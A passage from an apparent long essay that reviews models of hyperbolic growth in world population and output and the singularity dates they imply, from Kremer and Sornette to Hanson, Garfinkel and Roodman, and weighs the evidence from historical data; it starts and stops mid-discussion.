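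With a land share of one third, putting the lower values into Kremer's model reduces b to between 0 and 0.1, which nearly removes the acceleration. With a land share of one tenth, which Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, b is between 0.55 and 0.7. Evidence from twentieth-century laboratories may not apply to how farmers improved ploughs, but the calculation shows how much the theory depends on parameters that nobody can measure for most of history.

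Economists disagree about how to measure research productivity, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, considers the choice of metric central to the dispute. Bloom and colleagues count research productivity as constant only if a fixed number of researchers produces a constant percentage improvement. By this measure, a team that adds the same absolute amount every year has falling productivity. Falling productivity in this sense does not rule out hyperbolic growth. Steady effort yields shrinking percentage gains whenever φ is below 1, but growth can still accelerate if the number of people seeking ideas rises fast enough, as it can in Kremer's model.

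Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, raise a different objection. They use records of all US private firms with employees to examine two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. The part of a firm's growth that its own patents did not explain declined.

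Patents cover only some ideas, and the estimates don't establish causes. But if regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms held growth back, the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured need not be a permanent feature of discovery. Whatever the cause, a large increase in research effort has not made the US economy grow faster.

### How rising incomes break the loop

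Kremer's simple model has population adjusting instantly to the food supply. In his extended model this adjustment takes time, because people can multiply only so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population growth eventually can't keep pace, and income per person rises. At low incomes this makes population grow faster still, since fewer people die. At higher incomes people have fewer children. The reasons Kremer lists include that parents give up more income for time spent on children when wages are higher, and that families spend more on education.

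This fall in birth rates is part of the demographic transition, the change from high to low death and birth rates as countries develop. In the model, the loop itself causes the fall. Accelerating technology makes people richer, and richer people have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more inventors. Kremer expected population growth to decline for this reason, even without famine or environmental collapse.

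Scott Alexander explained this reading in his 2019 Slate Star Codex post on the cancelled singularity. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and more inventions, which raised output again. After the Industrial Revolution, a growing share of output went into machines and higher incomes instead. A tractor replaces farm workers, but it does not invent anything. Alexander therefore attributes the end of accelerating economic growth around 1960 to the end of accelerating population growth. He says AI that can do research could restore the loop by turning money into researchers again. He labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

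A shortage of people only partly explains why economic growth stopped accelerating. The demographic transition ended the acceleration of population growth, but the research effort measured by Bloom and colleagues kept growing at over 4% a year, much faster than population, because a larger share of people went into research. In Kremer's simple model, that should have raised growth rates sharply. Diminishing returns to research can explain why the extra researchers didn't keep output accelerating.

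Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and Jones asks what happens if the whole world does the same and population shrinks. With a constant population, ideas keep accumulating and living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly if φ is below 1. If population instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, the flow of new ideas shrinks so fast that the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Living standards then stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

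The ceiling on income per person may not be very high. If population falls by 1% a year and productivity initially grows by 1% a year, income per person ends up 170% above today's level with φ = 1, but only 60–90% above it with the values from Bloom and colleagues. Jones presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and notes that AI might keep ideas coming with fewer people.

### Inventions that combine older inventions

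A rival explanation is that new technologies often combine existing ones, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of parts. Growth could then accelerate even if the number of inventors stayed the same. Ten objects make 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of all sizes, counting single objects, while twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, build on an equation of this kind from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP), which holds that what exists now limits what can appear next. Leaving out extinction, it is

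M(t+1) = M(t) + A₁·C(M,1) + A₂·C(M,2) + A₃·C(M,3) + …

where M is the number of objects, C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and A_i is the share of those combinations that become real. If only pairs matter, the yearly increase is roughly proportional to M², which gives a hyperbola with b = 1. If combinations of every size matter, the increase is exponential in M, and growth is faster still.

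Bellina and colleagues fitted the pair version to world population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity date of about 2084. For world output from 700 to 2018, they used b = 1/2 and got about 2048. The population fit predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year around 2020, but the actual average was 75 million.

Its mechanism is also doubtful. The justification for the M² term treats reproduction as an interaction between pairs, but people in a city of a million don't have ten times as many children each as people in a town of 100,000. Kremer reaches the same equation with a more believable reason for growth to depend on population size.

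If new technologies come from combining pairs of existing ones, the rate of invention depends only on the stock of inventions, not on the number of inventors. In the idea-production equation, this means λ = 0 and φ = 2, so Kremer's objection to φ above 1 applies. The model also can't explain why Tasmania fell behind if all the isolated regions started with similar tools.

Combination doesn't have to produce a singularity. Bellina and colleagues treat US patents as combinations of technology codes, the categories assigned by the patent office. The number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes, but codes were added at a roughly constant rate for most of the record, so patents grew only exponentially over time. Solé, Amor and Valverde showed in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) that if technologies become obsolete on a characteristic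 time scale, the singularity disappears and inventions eventually accumulate at a constant rate.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues point out in *The TAP equation* (2022) that even the explosive version reaches infinity only in the continuous approximation, because when time moves in steps, each step adds a finite number of objects. Bellina and colleagues conclude that singularity dates need careful handling for this reason. But the steps make little practical difference. With yearly steps, their population equation still gives about 180 billion people in 2084 and about 55 trillion in 2090.

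## Singularity dates from markets and cities

In Kremer's model, population and technology speed up each other's growth. Quantities linked in this way should become infinite on the same date, so a forecaster can look for that date in several historical records. In *The End of the Growth Era?*, Johansen and Sornette tried this with two thousand years of world population data and with US share prices since 1790, and estimated the date as 2058 ± 5. Their longer 2001 paper added world output and five more stock indices, and estimated 2052 ± 10.

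Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, show why the quantities share a date. In one of their examples, with units chosen to remove the constants, population L and technology A follow

dA/dt = L·A and dL/dt = L·A^(3/4)

Population (L) and technology (A) would each grow only exponentially if the other were fixed. When both vary, L grows as 1/(t_s − t) and A as 1/(t_s − t)^(4/3), so both become infinite at time t_s.

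### Power laws with oscillations

Johansen and Sornette first fitted population with a simple power law, proportional to 1/(t_s − t)^z, where z equals 1/b in the general growth equation. This put the singularity in 2078. They then added a log-periodic oscillation, a wave around the trend whose peaks come closer together as the singularity approaches:

p(t) = A + [B + C·cos(ω·ln(t_s − t) + φ)] / (t_s − t)^z

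Here p is population, and A, B, C, ω and φ are constants. The wave repeats whenever the time remaining before the singularity shrinks by a fixed factor, about 2.7 for population. If one peak came 540 years before the singularity, the next three would come 200, 74 and 27 years before it. Sornette had first used such patterns to predict when pressure tanks for Ariane rockets would fail, and later looked for them before stock market crashes.

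Adding the oscillation cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. But Johansen and Sornette had at most nineteen data points to fit the formula's seven constants. They regarded only t_s, z and ω as physically important, since a standard calculation supplies A, B and C once the others are set, but all seven still come from the data. Only three of the points fall before 1500, although the fitted wave goes through more than a full cycle in that period. They also acknowledged that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so some of the wave may come from those models.

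To test the date, they refitted the formula after removing points from either end. Removing the oldest points barely changed the date, but removing the newest ones changed it more.

| Last population figure used | Fitted singularity date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The published range of 2052 ± 10 covers seven of their eight fits and leaves out the 2034 result, which they considered discrepant. The range describes how far the date moved between overlapping sets of data, not a statistical margin of error. Adding one data point, the UN's estimate that world population reached six billion in October 1999, moved the date by six years.

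### Stock indices and the choice of date

Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity date at 2040, 2050 or 2060 for six stock indices and fitted only the exponent. The exponents for the world stock index were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, respectively. Their table prints 2050 twice, but the matching graphs use 2060 for the last fit. Yakovenko calls these exponents consistent with 1, but mistakes them for population fits with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050.

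A larger exponent z can easily offset a later singularity date. Between 1900 and 2000, the three world-index curves rise by factors of 3.01, 3.03 and 3.06, so even a century of clean data would barely distinguish them. From 2000 to 2030, however, the first rises 3.4-fold and the last 2.2-fold.

Johansen and Sornette found it striking that the exponents for all the indices were close to 1, the value in Kremer's model. However, the Dow Jones exponent ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 and the S&P 500 exponent from 1.10 to 1.40. If those trends continue linearly, an exponent of exactly 1 would put the singularity at about 2076 for the Dow and about 2033 for the S&P, even though both indices track the US stock market.

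For the Dow, the authors also tried a more complex oscillating formula with nine constants. Three fits were almost equally good and gave dates of 2046, 2053 and 2067, while two poorer fits gave 2007 and 2009. They preferred the 2053 fit, which had the smallest error, though by less than one part in ten thousand, and whose other constants most resembled those they had found before market crashes. The Dow's agreement with population is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

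These fits use the logarithm of share prices, partly to allow for inflation, but taking a logarithm does not remove it. US consumer prices were lower in 1900 than in 1800, and then rose about twentyfold in the twentieth century, so the Dow would have accelerated even if real share values had grown at a steady rate.

The preferred fit implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025. Reaching the first target from 11,000 in 2000 required growth of about 7% a year, so a plain exponential would have predicted it about as well. The forecast failed badly on the second target, which required growth of about 15% a year after the first.

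Sornette's later work with Hüsler did not reproduce the population date either. With data from 1850 to 1965, they got a growth exponent of 2 and a singularity in 1988. With data from 1970 to 2008, they got the year 3939, and an exponential fitted just as well. They concluded that population growth had settled at about 1% a year, which would bring the total above 13 billion by 2079. Growth has since fallen below that rate. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, their singularity dates ranged from 2129 to 2304, depending on the period of data they used.

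### The date as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette did not expect any of these quantities to become infinite. Their formula gives the Dow a finite value even in 2053, about 80 billion. They compared the singularity to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised equations, the coin's speed becomes infinite at a definite moment, but friction stops it abruptly just before then. They likewise expected the limits of a finite Earth to end the acceleration near the calculated date.

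They also argued that new inventions of the familiar kind could not prevent this, because past inventions had produced the acceleration. Their scenarios for what might follow the growth era included a severe recession caused by environmental damage, a society that valued knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, which might start a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later.

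Hüsler and Sornette's date of 1988 looks more plausible as the date of a change of regime than as a forecast of infinite population, since population growth had stopped accelerating about two decades earlier. But if that was the change of regime, the population data give no reason to expect another around 2052.

### The dispute over log-periodic fits

Stock market crashes are a better test of the method than world population, because there are more of them and forecasters can check the results within months. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues objected that analysts were fitting seven or nine constants to noisy data and had only a few crashes to test the fits on. They also disclosed that one of them had bought $1 million of options in May 1995, based on a log-periodic prediction that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of the month, but the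 crash did not happen.

The same method had correctly predicted a fall in October 1997. The major low points of the S&P 500 before that fall came at shrinking intervals of 403, 182, 97 and 44 days. The pattern implied another drop by the end of November, but none occurred.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, the economist James Feigenbaum accepted that the oscillations were there but asked whether chance could explain them. He examined daily changes in the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987. The oscillation was statistically significant in the data from 1980 to 1987, but not after he removed the last year. The best fit to the shortened record predicted a crash in June 1986. He also found that the formula fitted the period before a fall of less than 1% in 1985.

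Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, called it naive to remove the data closest to a critical point, where the signal should be strongest. Feigenbaum, in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, answered that the remaining years still covered most of the supposed pattern. Sornette and Johansen's objection is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a forecaster has to work without the final year. The objection also counts against their reading of population, because the data closest to 2052 come from after 1970, when growth was slowing.

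Sornette and Johansen agreed that log-periodic oscillations alone do not prove that a system is near a critical point, since many systems far from one also have them. The argument for 2052 therefore depends on the theory of feedback as well as on the oscillations.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that the error of a log-periodic fit depends strongly on some combinations of constants and hardly at all on others. The singularity date is among those with little effect, so a forecaster can move it a long way without making the fit noticeably worse. Brée and colleagues concluded that the usual ranges around predicted dates are probably too narrow. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, blamed several of the disputes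 on how quickly the method had changed, and set out what they considered best practice.

### Cities that must keep innovating

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, derived a finite-time singularity from a comparison of cities. The group, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, found that many properties of a city follow

Y = Y₀·N^β

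where N is its population, Y is the quantity of interest and Y₀ is a constant. In US metropolitan areas, β was 1.12 for total wages, 1.27 for new patents and 1.16 for serious crimes. A city with twice the population therefore has about 2.17 times the wages, or 9% more per person. Housing rose in proportion to population, while the number of petrol stations rose more slowly, with β = 0.77.

The group then supposed that a city spends its output on maintaining its residents, at a cost of R per person per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. This gives

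dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, the city's population follows an S-curve. If β is above 1 and output exceeds maintenance, the population grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date. Once maintenance is small compared with output, the growth is hyperbolic, with b = β − 1.

In practice the city would run short of resources first. If output per person then fell below R, the city would shrink. Smaller cities produce less per person, so the decline would speed up. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that only a major innovation can prevent this, by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth.

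Their approximate formula for the time to the singularity is

time left = E / [(β − 1)·R] × N^(1−β)

They take E/R, the time an average person needs to become productive, to be about 20 years. With β = 1.1 and a million residents, the first factor is 200 years and the second is 0.25, so their product is 50 years. For a city of ten million, the product is 40 years.

Suppose that an innovation resets the clock each time this city doubles in size, and that the formula's constants stay the same. The successive deadlines are 50, 47, 44 and 41 years, each about 7% shorter than the last. Infinitely many such intervals add up to only about 750 years. The resets therefore only postpone the singularity, because by then the city would need major innovations infinitely often.

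These times depend heavily on the exponent. With β = 1.2, which the group gives as typical of wealth and innovation, the time for a city of a million people is only about six years. They cite New York as evidence for the cycles because its growth rate rose and fell in successively shorter waves. An exponent of 1.09 fits those waves well, but the data come from a single city.

### Objections to the city model

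The growth equation takes an exponent estimated by comparing different cities at one time and applies it to a single city as it grows. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) rejects that step in its title. Large cities may have higher wages because they attract skilled workers or host particular industries. If so, a small city that doubled its population would not necessarily see the wage increase that the comparison between cities implies.

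The exponent also depends on how a city's boundaries are drawn. *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* (2016) reports that the exponents agree across cities only if the boundaries capture how each city functions. Bettencourt and colleagues had tried to ensure this by using commuting areas instead of administrative limits.

Even with good city boundaries, the singularity depends on assuming that output follows a power law. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) also considers a city whose output per person rises with the logarithm of its population. Growth is then double exponential, with no singularity date. The two curves are hard to distinguish in city data. Under a power law with β = 1.1, output per person is 58% higher in a city of ten million than in one of 100,000. A logarithmic curve through the same two endpoints differs from the power law by less than 3% at a population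 of one million.

The equation also assumes that a city turns its extra output into extra residents. Many of those residents move from elsewhere, so one city can grow this way for a while, but all cities together cannot grow faster than the population that supplies them. For the world as a whole, the assumption fails because richer people have fewer children, as in Kremer's extended model.

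## One accelerating curve or a series of jumps

In the city model, each major innovation starts a new cycle, and growth accelerates within the cycle. Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) also divides the history of world output into stages, but growth is steady within each stage and accelerates only in the transitions between them. A forecaster who accepts this account expects another sudden change in the growth rate rather than infinite output.

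### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from a series for world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had built out of population estimates. He replaced the figures before 10,000 BC with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence, which suggests about ten thousand people two million years ago. To the resulting 54 data points he fitted three exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry. If x is the output of an old mode and y that of a new one, he combined them as

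total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the total is x + y. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so the changeover is sharp, while an a near zero makes it gradual. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with the new mode's weight equal to y^a/(x^a + y^a). The last column of the table uses that weight to show how long each changeover takes.

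| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output it added | a | Years for its weight to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 | about 2,400 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 | about 430 |

Farming replaced hunting within three of farming's doubling times, whereas industry needs nearly seventy of its own to replace farming. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

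A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, which the world economy has never approached. In the fit Hanson preferred, the economy is only halfway into the industrial mode. That fit gives world growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, but actual growth since 2000 has been nearer 3%, so its estimates have been too high since he published it.

His other version adds four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits about as well, though the 58-year mode has no obvious meaning and seems only to imitate a slow transition. Using data up to 1900, this version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth.

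A single hyperbola fitted to the same series became infinite in 2004. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for either set of modes. This comparison is biased toward the modes, because each set has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three.

### When the next mode might start

Hanson estimated the speed of a next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Farming grew 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. He also counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, and hunting grew 152 times faster than that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of between 1 and 2.5 weeks.

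To estimate when the next mode would take over, he counted how many times each earlier mode doubled while it was dominant. The counts were 7.6 for farming, 8.9 for hunting and 16 for brains. If industry doubles that many times from 2020, the next mode takes over in about 2067, 2075 or 2120. When he instead counted how much each mode had added to total output, two of the three dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. The four-exponential version gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

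The method can't do much better with only two or three past changeovers as data. The abstract of a later version claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Hanson was bolder in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, where he expected the economy to shift within a century or so to doubling every month or faster, with the shift taking about five years.

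One more jump would leave output finite, but Roodman pointed out in an online discussion of the model that Hanson's reasoning can be extended to further jumps. Suppose every new mode lasts eight doublings and grows 144 times faster than the last. If the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, it lasts about 18 weeks, its successor about 21 hours, and the one after that nine minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into nineteen weeks. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable and expected physical limits to end the process within a few decades at most.

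Hanson's numbers also show why a hyperbola can fit growth that came in jumps. The growth exponent b is the number of times the growth rate doubles for each doubling of output. Between hunting and farming, the rate doubled 7.9 times while output doubled 8.9 times, so b is 0.89. Between farming and industry, the rate doubled 7.2 times while output doubled 7.6 times, so b is 0.95. A regression on the whole record will therefore give a b near 1, as Kremer's did, whether growth accelerated all along or jumped twice.

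### Guesswork in the ancient record

To tell a series of jumps from a smooth curve, a forecaster needs reliable growth rates between the jumps. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) compared six datasets of world population and concluded that all are educated guesswork. Very few are independent. Newberry thought the HYDE database was the most accurate, but its figures before the twentieth century are nearly identical to those in a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied partly on the population density of gorillas for dates before 10,000 BC. Kremer took most of his figures from the same atlas.

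The output figures also assume that the relation between population and income per person in recent centuries held in earlier ones, because De Long used it to infer earlier incomes. The figures for ancient world output are therefore calculated by multiplying two guesses, one for population and one for income per person.

Some of the population guesses depend on how the guesser expected populations to grow. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) reports that McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for AD 1 partly because it was closer to the exponential they expected. They also gave 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. The biologist Edward Deevey, a common source for earlier dates, assumed that people spread over more land and lived more densely on it. *Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) notes that these assumptions produce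 accelerating growth by construction.

Even so, Birchenall could fit Deevey's series well with three constant rates: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since. He also found that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depended heavily on including the modern data.

### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined these estimates and newer archaeological datasets. He found very little support for the claim that growth had risen in proportion to output since farming began. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population before 1700, his range for b was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth.

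Garfinkel accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a long-standing trend does. Earlier economies got their energy from plants and muscle, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. Several of these obstacles to growth disappeared within a few centuries. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have given the Old World's population a one-time boost.

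Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted much of the criticism of the data and showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the estimate for the year 1. Suppose the world grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the preceding ten thousand years. Kremer's population figures show growth of only about 40-fold over that period, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the true increase by 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears.

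Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration with random variation. He argued that three exponentials need more constants and fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading unevenly across the world need not look like two exponentials added together. He also thought the exact shape of growth between 1500 and 1800 was uncertain. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

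Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, not whether it is above 0. His own estimate of b for world output was about 0.55. He still found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, because when he fitted his model to data up to 1700, output as high as that recorded for 1820 had only a small chance of occurring.

Garfinkel's critique removes most of the support that the period before 1500 seemed to give to a hyperbolic law. It is much weaker evidence that the Industrial Revolution was the last event of its kind. Christiano summarized the case from growth history for a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and he thought even that was a large departure from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

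### Nielsen's hyperbola without a takeoff

Ron Nielsen, an environmental researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015), he plots the inverse of population, finds straight lines, and concludes that there was no period of stagnation and so no takeoff from it. In his view, the Industrial Revolution did not affect population growth. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) extends the argument to world output and to the past two million years.

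Nielsen is right that a hyperbola has no takeoff point, so a steep rise after 1800 does not by itself prove that a new mechanism was at work. But he needs several hyperbolas to fit the population record. The first major one in the last 12,000 years would have reached infinity in 104 BC. By his account, population began to leave that curve around 425 BC, when there were about 140 million people. The growth rate fell from 0.25% a year in 500 BC to 0.07% in AD 500. His constants for AD 500–1200 imply a singularity in 2013, and those for 1400–1950 imply one in 2037. For world output, the implied date is 1979.

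The predicted date of a singularity also changes with the part of the record being fitted. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating growth between about 1300 and 1950 gives a singularity late in the twentieth century, while extrapolating growth between the years 500 and 1000 gives one around 2100.

Yakovenko used the same inverse plot and saw a sharp change around 1700, where Nielsen saw none. Nielsen trusts his data because different authors' estimates for the years since AD 400 mostly agree to within 10%, but Guinnane's history of the atlas shows that such agreement comes partly from copying.

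Nielsen's mechanism is weaker still. He assumes a constant "force of procreation" per person, but a constant surplus of births over deaths per person gives exponential growth. He gets hyperbolic growth by making the growth rate proportional to everyone's combined force. Like the pair model of Bellina and colleagues, his mechanism does not explain why the growth rate should rise with population.

### Newer evidence on growth before 1800

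England has much better records than the world as a whole. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated its productivity from 1250 to 1870, accounting for plagues, which raised wages by killing workers. By their estimates, productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

These estimates fit poorly with Nielsen's claim that nothing changed, but they count less against Kremer's model. On Nielsen's curve, world population grew about 0.12% a year in the late Middle Ages. If landowners receive a third of output, that rate requires productivity growth of only 0.4% a decade in Kremer's model. Growth that slow is hard to distinguish from zero, and the estimates cover only England. The dates also fit Hanson's slow changeover, in which world growth had already risen from 0.08% to about 0.2% a year by 1600.

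The economist Thomas Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that the additive model outperforms the exponential one and gives better long-term forecasts. If so, percentage growth slows between jumps, and extrapolating even an exponential trend will produce forecasts that are too high.

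For earlier periods, archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough measure of population. *A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman, Gil and colleagues, 2024) summarises three decades of such work. Populations on nearly every continent grew roughly exponentially for long periods, but with recessions in between, and some stayed level for centuries or millennia. Growth came in several waves, among foragers as well as farmers. Regional swings might average out across the world, but they show no sign of a single farming mode with a fixed growth rate.

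Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) show in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that the archaeological remains are too coarse to reveal actual population growth rates. This weakens all the archaeological evidence, including Garfinkel's.

Hanson saw support for his model in stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and in a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembled much later ones. He took them as signs that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established. Such a long acceleration is hard to reconcile with his original fit, in which farming took over within about 2,400 years.

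### Two forecasts from the same numbers

Both readings in the table start from a world economy of 100 in 2026, growing at 3% a year. The hyperbola has b = 0.9, the exponent implied by Hanson's steps. For the jump, growth stays at 3% until 2075, one of Hanson's dates, and then becomes 150 times faster, so output doubles every eight weeks. The last column shows the outcome if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off.

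| Year | Hyperbola | Growth rate of the hyperbola | Jump in 2075 | No further jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 3% | 100 | 100 |
| 2036 | 142 | 4.1% | 135 | 135 |
| 2046 | 237 | 6.5% | 182 | 182 |
| 2056 | 633 | 16% | 246 | 246 |
| 2060 | 1,610 | 37% | 277 | 277 |
| 2076 | infinite since 2063 | – | 39,000 | 448 |
| 2126 | – | – | physically impossible | 2,010 |

Ancient data could help separate the readings only if they were much more accurate. Between the years 1 and 1500, a steady doubling time of 909 years gives 3.1-fold growth, and von Foerster's hyperbola gives 3.8-fold growth. Kremer's figures show about 2.5-fold growth. If his estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, actual growth could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 3.7-fold.

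Future growth rates are a more practical test of the hyperbola. On this curve, world growth should pass 4% a year by 2036 and 6% by the mid-2040s, so another two decades at 3% would count heavily against it. Those two decades would be almost no evidence for or against a jump, because a sector that makes up one billionth of the economy and doubles every eight weeks would match the rest of the economy in under five years.

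Evidence for a coming jump would therefore have to come from small, fast-growing parts of the economy. For the last jump, Hanson points in hindsight to the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson also observes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so a forecaster can't identify the exception by its speed alone while it is still small.

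## World output and Roodman's projected explosion

Neither a hyperbola nor a series of exponentials allows for chance events, such as a plague or the early invention of the wheel, that change the size of the economy and so all later growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added such shocks to the hyperbolic growth equation and fitted it to 12,000 years of gross world product, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. The median year in which the fitted equation reaches infinite output is 2047. Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did not take this result literally. He wanted to compare the usual forecast, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century, with a much longer record.

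### The output series

Roodman estimated world output by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied 4 million people by $400 each in 1990 prices, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion, twice its level in 2000.

Most of the early population figures come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas, which contains a lot of guesswork. Maddison had estimated incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and for dates from 1500 on. For the gaps between those dates, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population, which is probably wrong for the Black Death. In his series, income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European survivors grew richer.

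Roodman began his data series in 10,000 BCE because older figures are even more conjectural and ideas may have spread quite differently before language. After 1950 he used one figure per decade, plus 2019, because he suspected that the booms and recessions in annual figures would bias the growth exponent downward.

### Growth with random shocks

Kremer's regressions had treated the error in each period's growth rate as a separate random number. But Roodman's observations are anywhere from nine to 5,000 years apart, and a shock early in a long interval has centuries to compound. He therefore used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that receive random shocks at every instant, which economists also use to price stock options. With Y for gross world product, his equation is

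dY = (s·Y^(1+b) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+b))·dW

The term s·Y^(1+b) produces hyperbolic growth, with s as its constant. The term δ·Y adds decay or growth at a fixed percentage rate. The last term adds the shocks, where dW is a random step whose variance equals the time elapsed and σ sets its scale.

Roodman chose the form of the last term because it makes the equation solvable. With that form, Y^(−b) follows an equation already known in finance. Under plain hyperbolic growth, Y^(−b) falls in a straight line. In the random version, it fluctuates as it falls, and output becomes infinite if it reaches zero. It can also drift upward and never reach zero, so Roodman hoped the random version would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

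The equation gives a probability distribution for each observation based on the one before it. Roodman chose the values of the four constants that made the recorded sequence most likely. When he tested this method on simulated histories, its estimates of b had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. The test was tilted towards his method because his own equation had generated the histories.

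### The estimate of 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from output in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, and the 95% range for that median is 16 years either way. With the constants fixed at their best estimates, chance still spreads the middle 80% of explosions from about 2041 to 2056.

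Roodman fitted four versions of the series. The last column gives the chance that a history starting at the series' first date would never explode.

| Data used | b | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
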